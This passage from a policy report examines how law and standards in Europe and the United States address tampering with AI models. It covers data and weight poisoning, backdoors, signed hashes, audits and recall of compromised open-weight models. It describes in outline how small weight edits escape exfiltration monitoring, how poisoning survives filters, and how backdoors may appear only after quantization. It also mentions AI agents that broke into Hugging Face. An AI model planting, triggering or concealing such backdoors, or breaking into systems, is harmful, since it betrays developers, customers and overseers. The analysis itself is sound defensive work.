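The objection is sound for prompts and filters, but requiring two approvals need not take long. Software companies routinely have a second engineer review urgent changes, and a large AI company can keep two approvers on duty at all hours. It could also let one person switch a feature off or restore the last approved version. This is much safer than letting one person write new instructions, because everyone has already accepted the earlier version. Restoring the previous code and prompt would probably have been the fastest fix for Grok in July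 2025.

Training and testing new weights takes weeks or months anyway, so an extra day for signatures and an independent check would add little delay. A customer such as the Defense Department may want far longer for its own tests, and in the meantime it has to use an older model that may contain known faults. The separation that keeps Anthropic from tampering with Claude during an operation also keeps it from sending an urgent fix for that model.

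## Legal duties and policy proposals in Europe and the United States

Almost every safeguard described so far is voluntary. Usually, only a law or a contract can make a developer sign its weights, let inspectors examine them or keep a log of changes. A law can require a security programme, meaning access controls, background checks, written policies and staff to carry them out. It can also require evidence that a particular model is unaltered, such as a match between the hash of the weights on a server and that of the approved version. European and American rules mostly require security programmes, but a company with an excellent programme can still deliver a tampered model.

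| European instrument | Who is bound | Who checks | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Suppliers of high-risk AI systems | Usually the supplier itself, then national authorities | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the largest general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office | August 2, 2025, with enforcement since August 2, 2026 |
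| Code of practice | Developers that signed it | The AI Office, with some outside security reviews | As for Article 55 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of hardware and software sold in the EU | Usually the maker itself, then national authorities | September 11, 2026 for reporting, December 11, 2027 for the rest |

### Poisoning in high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, has strict rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires suppliers to take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data (data poisoning) or the pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning). Suppliers must also make their systems resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter them by exploiting vulnerabilities.

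That last phrase doesn't cover a chief executive who orders a secret change to his own company's model, because he is not a third party. The article also sets no test for success. It doesn't mention hashes, signatures or reference copies, and lets the supplier choose solutions appropriate to the risk.

Suppose a bank builds a credit-scoring system on an open-weight model. Article 15 requires the bank to guard against poisoning in the base model, even though the bank didn't train it and knows least about its training. No scanner can rule out poisoning, and the bank may not even be entitled to the model's documentation. Developers can show they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which commits them to give documentation to companies that build on their models, normally within 14 days of a request. According to *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online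 edition, this commitment doesn't cover models under a free and open-source licence that meet the Act's conditions, unless they are among the largest.

For now the bank has no such duty. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, an amendment called the AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, which would otherwise have begun to apply in August 2026.

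### Security rules written mainly against theft

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*). The European Commission's *Recital 115*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says developers should consider risks including accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, cyberattacks and theft. It suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets.

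The code turns this into a commitment to limit the risks of unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. According to ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, developers must, among other things, prevent staff from copying weights to unmanaged devices, restrict entry to data centres, inspect those sites for unauthorised people or devices, and run background checks on certain employees and contractors.

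Many of these measures also protect integrity, since an intruder who can't reach the weights can't edit them. But editing the weights requires write access, which theft doesn't, and may involve sending very little data in. Stealing a model of 8 billion weights means sending out about 16 gigabytes, which a monitoring system can detect. The seven neurons that Microsoft's researchers rewrote in the Lazarus experiment contain roughly 84,000 weights, or 168 kilobytes. A developer that monitors only for large outgoing transfers would miss an edit of that size.

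The commitment's two exemptions also make more sense for theft than for tampering. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, because a thief would gain little that isn't already public. But a weaker model can still serve millions of people, and an attacker could plant a backdoor in it. The commitment also ends once the developer publishes the weights, since they can no longer be stolen, but that is when impostors and altered copies begin to circulate.

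### Reports to the AI Office

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires developers that signed it to send the AI Office a report on each covered model before releasing it. The security section describes the developer's security goal, its protective measures and how those measures meet the goal. The developer must justify any departure from the measures listed in the code and attach available reports from outside security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. If a deliberate change to the model undermines the report's argument that the risks are acceptable, the developer must finish a new assessment before releasing the changed version.

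Besides describing its programme, the developer could give the AI Office a hash of the weights for every released version. This would take almost no effort and reveal no secrets. Years later, the Office could check whether a suspicious copy matched the version the developer had reported.

The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A developer has five days to report its model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach and two days if the model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. OpenAI discovered on July 20 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so an initial report would have been due by July 25. A Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported their models' break-ins before they became public, according to CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*.

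These deadlines fit a dormant backdoor less well, because a backdoor that nobody has used hasn't yet caused a breach, a death or any of the other harms that trigger them. A developer that finds one would still have to update its report within "a reasonable amount of time" and give the AI Office access to the update within five business days of completing it. Incident reports go to the AI Office and national authorities, so customers who run the affected model could learn of the backdoor much later.

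### The Commission's first requests

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It says it can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require measures against risks, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the Commission can arrange independent evaluations with access to source code.

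An evaluator with this access could do much of what the code leaves out, such as hashing the deployed weights, comparing them with saved checkpoints and searching for hidden behaviour. It is less certain that the AI Office has enough people to do this. Of its 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*), and investigating even one large model could occupy several of them for months.

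The Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them August 29, but the press had reported them by August 26. The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, says in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the security questions are mainly about how developers prevent humans or AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. If a developer doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

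More than 30 companies received requests about copyright, many because they had not published the required summary of their training data. Such summaries could help an investigator a little by showing that a developer used a source later found to be contaminated. But a summary of trillions of words can't show whether the training data included 250 particular documents.

### Products that contain a model

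The Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, comes closer to a duty of integrity. It requires makers of digital products to protect programs, data and configuration from unauthorised modification and to report corruption. They must deliver security updates and keep a list of the software components in each product. A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and must also inform affected users. A backdoor in a product's model would probably count as such a vulnerability if attackers were triggering it.

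The Act defines software as computer code, so it is debatable whether it covers a file of weights published alone. It does cover a product that contains the weights, such as a camera that recognises faces. It covers an online service only if a product needs the service to work and the product's maker is responsible for the service, so a chatbot that people use through a web browser would normally fall outside it. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), an individual's proposal for a technical standard, therefore overstates the Act's scope in stating that models deployed as services are products under it.

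Open-source suppliers have lighter duties. Volunteers who publish software without any commercial activity have none. The Act uses the term "stewards" for organisations that support open-source projects meant for commercial use. Stewards need a security policy and must cooperate with authorities, but they don't face fines. A company that puts an open-source component in its product must check it with due care and tell its maintainer about any vulnerability it finds. This is a reasonable way to protect volunteers, but it also means that someone who quantizes models as a hobby has no duties under the Act to the companies that use the copies.

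### Guidance, audits and an accord in the United States

The US has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, but its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance. A 2024 NIST publication on secure development of generative AI is more specific about integrity than the European laws. It recommends that developers analyse training data for signs of poisoning and tampering before using it, and that they provide hashes or digital signatures for their models. A company that followed this advice would give its customers evidence about the files they receive, but nobody checks whether companies follow it.

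Congress can require more of military suppliers. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it buys, covering risks such as data poisoning, tampering and insider threats, and to include it in contracts. The framework would bind contractors, and the Department would check their compliance. The law mainly describes the subjects to cover, so how much evidence contractors must supply depends on the framework and the contracts.

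Some states have turned to auditors. Illinois SB 315 deals with annual audits, and California's approach involves a registry of auditors. An auditor can learn whether a company has a procedure for approving changes by reading its policies and interviewing staff. To check whether the company followed that procedure, the auditor can pick servers at random, hash the weights and prompts on them, and look for two valid approvals of each hash. This second kind of audit needs more access but not much computing.

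Even an audit with full access can miss a brief change if it covers only the system's current state. The outdated instructions behind Grok's praise of Hitler were active for 16 hours. One inspection at a random moment in the year would have had about a 1 in 550 chance of falling within that period. An auditor therefore also needs a tamper-proof log of changes.

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. The auditor could become useful if the companies allow hash comparisons and publish the results, but customers would learn little about a particular model from a general opinion that the controls are sound.

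### Four proposals for the US government

Banerjee and Aarne argue that companies acting alone can't defend themselves against foreign intelligence services. They make four proposals for government action, which cover only the most advanced general-purpose models to spare smaller developers the cost.

The first proposal, from Banerjee and Aarne, is a programme of staged attacks on AI companies. Its model is a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used only publicly available tools to attack American military networks and simulated attacks on critical infrastructure. The weaknesses the team exposed led to the creation of what became US Cyber Command. In the proposed programme, intelligence agencies would try to break into AI companies, while specialist firms with various levels of access would try to poison models. The firms would work on copies of the training systems, since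 a successful attack on a real training run could waste millions of dollars. One or two AI companies would volunteer at first, and by the third year participation could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts.

The government would pay, and the developer could act on the results immediately. Customers would learn much less, because the detailed results would be classified and only anonymised lessons would circulate among the participating companies. A hospital choosing between two models couldn't find out which developer had failed. Banerjee and Aarne are also unsure how to stage an attack on pre-training data, a weakness shown by the 250-document experiment.

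The second proposal is for NIST to write security standards with three levels. Each level describes the attackers that a company should be able to withstand.

| Level | Attackers | Staff | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees, well-funded terrorists | About 10 | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by many foreign intelligence agencies | About 100 for a year | Up to $10 million |
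| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 for several years | Close to $1 billion |

The standards would include checking that deployed weights match a signed hash and proving to users which model and system prompt they are using. Both would be evidence of integrity in the full sense. The levels suit break-ins better than poisoning, because an attacker's budget is a poor guide to the danger when one person can write 250 poisoned documents. Companies would bear the cost of the standards and could decline to adopt them. Banerjee and Aarne expect government buyers to encourage adoption by using the levels as benchmarks, which would work best for developers that want federal contracts.

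The third proposal is a centre where developers, cloud companies and security agencies exchange warnings. The White House's AI Action Plan of 2025 also recommended an information-sharing centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Banerjee and Aarne object that the plan's centre is for critical-infrastructure companies that use AI and excludes AI developers. They also want legal protection for companies that share details of attacks such as data poisoning, because competitors that exchange technical information risk violating antitrust law.

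Their list of members contains five American developers, four cloud companies and four government agencies. If an agency discovered that attackers had poisoned a member's coding model, it could tell the developer, and the developer and the cloud companies could stop offering the model. But if the model was open-weight, many people would be running copies made by groups such as lmstudio-community, which aren't on the list. Hugging Face isn't on it either, although it is better placed than any agency to reach those groups. A centre meant to protect users of open-weight models would need the hubs and the main repackagers as members.

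Under the fourth proposal, government research agencies would hire three programme managers. One would work on detecting subverted models, one on securing the computers used for training, and one on getting useful work from models that nobody fully trusts. Taxpayers would fund the research, and any developer could use the published results.

Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a filter that catches 99.9 per cent of poisoned documents. An attacker who needs 250 to survive must then plant about 250,000. They calculate that these would make up only 0.00029 per cent of a dataset of 100 trillion tokens, which they take as a sign of how accurate filters have to be. But the filter also makes the attacker do a thousand times as much work, which would be too much for most lone attackers. This estimate assumes that the attacker can't learn which documents get through. Someone who can test documents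 against the filter needs to plant far fewer, so developers have to keep its workings secret.

Parts of this agenda had official support before Banerjee and Aarne wrote. The Action Plan endorsed a sharing centre and research on controlling untrusted models, and IARPA, an intelligence research agency, had run TrojAI, a programme on detecting backdoors. NIST's guidance already recommended signatures. The most original parts of their agenda are the staged attacks, the integrity levels and the place for developers in the sharing centre. The defence act's security framework overlaps with the second proposal, but applies only to military suppliers.

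### Choosing a model by its country of origin

Governments can also take the much easier step of refusing models from countries they distrust. In early 2025, Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek's app from government devices. The defence act for 2026 goes further and orders the Defense Department to exclude AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent, the investment company High-Flyer, from its systems, with some exceptions.

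NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. It found that agents built on one of them were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks as agents built on the American models tested. The same model complied with 94 per cent of plainly harmful requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safety rules, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models did.

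These weaknesses are good reasons to prefer another model or to add safeguards, but they don't show that anyone tampered with the model. They appeared in ordinary tests, and a developer that spends little on safety training would produce a model with the same weaknesses. A better test result could not have ruled out a backdoor either.

Supporters of a ban can base their best argument on this uncertainty. If no test can rule out a backdoor, a buyer has to rely on the developer's honesty, and a Chinese company may be unable to refuse a secret order from its government. American courts and auditors also have little power over such a company if it cheats. A model's origin is very easy to check when the model comes straight from its developer. A defence ministry with several good alternatives loses little by excluding one supplier, so excluding one can make sense even if the chance of a backdoor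 is small.

A ban based on a model's country of origin is harder to apply to derived models, including the many large American ones built on Chinese originals. These models would be allowed if the ban depended only on who the seller is. Extending it to every model derived from a Chinese one would require officials to trace ancestry through labels that uploaders write themselves. Comparing weights can expose some false labels, but it takes more work than reading the labels.

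A ban also does not stop attacks on approved models. Anyone can publish poisoned web pages that an American developer later collects, and an employee in California can edit weights for a foreign government or for private reasons. Excluding foreign suppliers makes it harder to use one developer's model to check another's. It can also remove useful tools, such as the Chinese open-weight model that helped Hugging Face investigate the July intrusion.

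It is therefore sensible to consider a model's origin when choosing a supplier for military or intelligence work, where the possible harm is large and alternatives exist. But origin is a poor substitute for checking files, because an approved model needs the same hashes, signatures and restrictions on what it may do as any other. The ban also benefits a company least if it runs the model without internet access and reviews all its output.

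### Recalling a compromised open-weight model

The Commission can ask a developer to withdraw or recall an open-weight model, but deleting the repository leaves every downloaded copy in place, and nobody has a list of who holds those copies. A carmaker recalling cars with faulty brakes, by contrast, can trace most of the owners through registration records. Deleting the repository could also do harm by removing the reference copy that users need for comparison. Marking the repository as compromised and blocking automatic downloads would be safer.

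The makers of derived models are easier to find than the users. Hugging Face knows which accounts uploaded the 151,448 models that list Qwen as their base, and it could message all of them within hours. Without Hugging Face, each maker would have to pass a warning to the next. If 80 per cent of makers passed it on, it would reach the maker of a model five generations from the base only about a third of the time (0.8^5 = 0.33). Makers whose models don't name their base, or name the wrong one, would get no message either way.

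Under European law, information mostly flows from companies that modify or use a model to its developer or the authorities. The code asks developers to make it easy for these companies to report incidents to either, and Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. For a warning to reach everyone who runs a derived model, someone would have to pass it in the other direction, and most people who make derived models have no duty to help. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a modifier as the developer of a new model only if the change used more than a third of the original's training compute, and quantization uses almost none.

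Sharif suggests part of a technical solution, in which a company signs every answer its model gives and publishes a notice at a fixed web address if somebody steals the signing key. Customers' programs check the key and reject answers signed with a withdrawn one. The proposal expired on October 2, 2026, without becoming a standard. It withdraws only keys, but a hub or a developer could recall models in much the same way by publishing a signed list of the hashes of compromised files. Programs that load models could check the list at every start and refuse any file on it, even if the user had never heard of the problem.

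Quantized, merged and fine-tuned versions would each need their own entry, and whoever made the list would first have to decide whether each version was still dangerous, since further training might have removed the backdoor from some of them. Copies would need checking even if the original seemed safe. Sharif cites research on models that appear harmless at full precision and misbehave only after quantization, with a success rate of 88.7 per cent.

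Somebody also has to decide which models belong on the list. A model's developer knows it best but has the most to lose by admitting a fault, and a rival or a hostile government might report a sound model as faulty to damage its maker. Hugging Face can disable repositories that break its rules, as it did with the fake Privacy Filter. Anyone could read the malicious script in that case, but a hidden behaviour in a model's weights is harder to prove. Since the sale, Hugging Face would also be making the decision as a subsidiary of Nvidia, which publishes competing models. The AI Office has the legal power to act against developers covered by the AI Act, but not against a volunteer in another country who made a popular copy.

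A workable arrangement could borrow from how the software industry handles vulnerabilities. An independent body would receive the report, give the developer a short time to respond, and have a second laboratory reproduce the hidden behaviour. It would then publish the trigger, the affected hashes and the known descendants. Publishing the trigger lets the makers of derived models test their own versions, but it also lets criminals use the backdoor wherever the model is still running. The hubs and cloud companies would therefore need the warning a few days before everyone else, so they could block the files.
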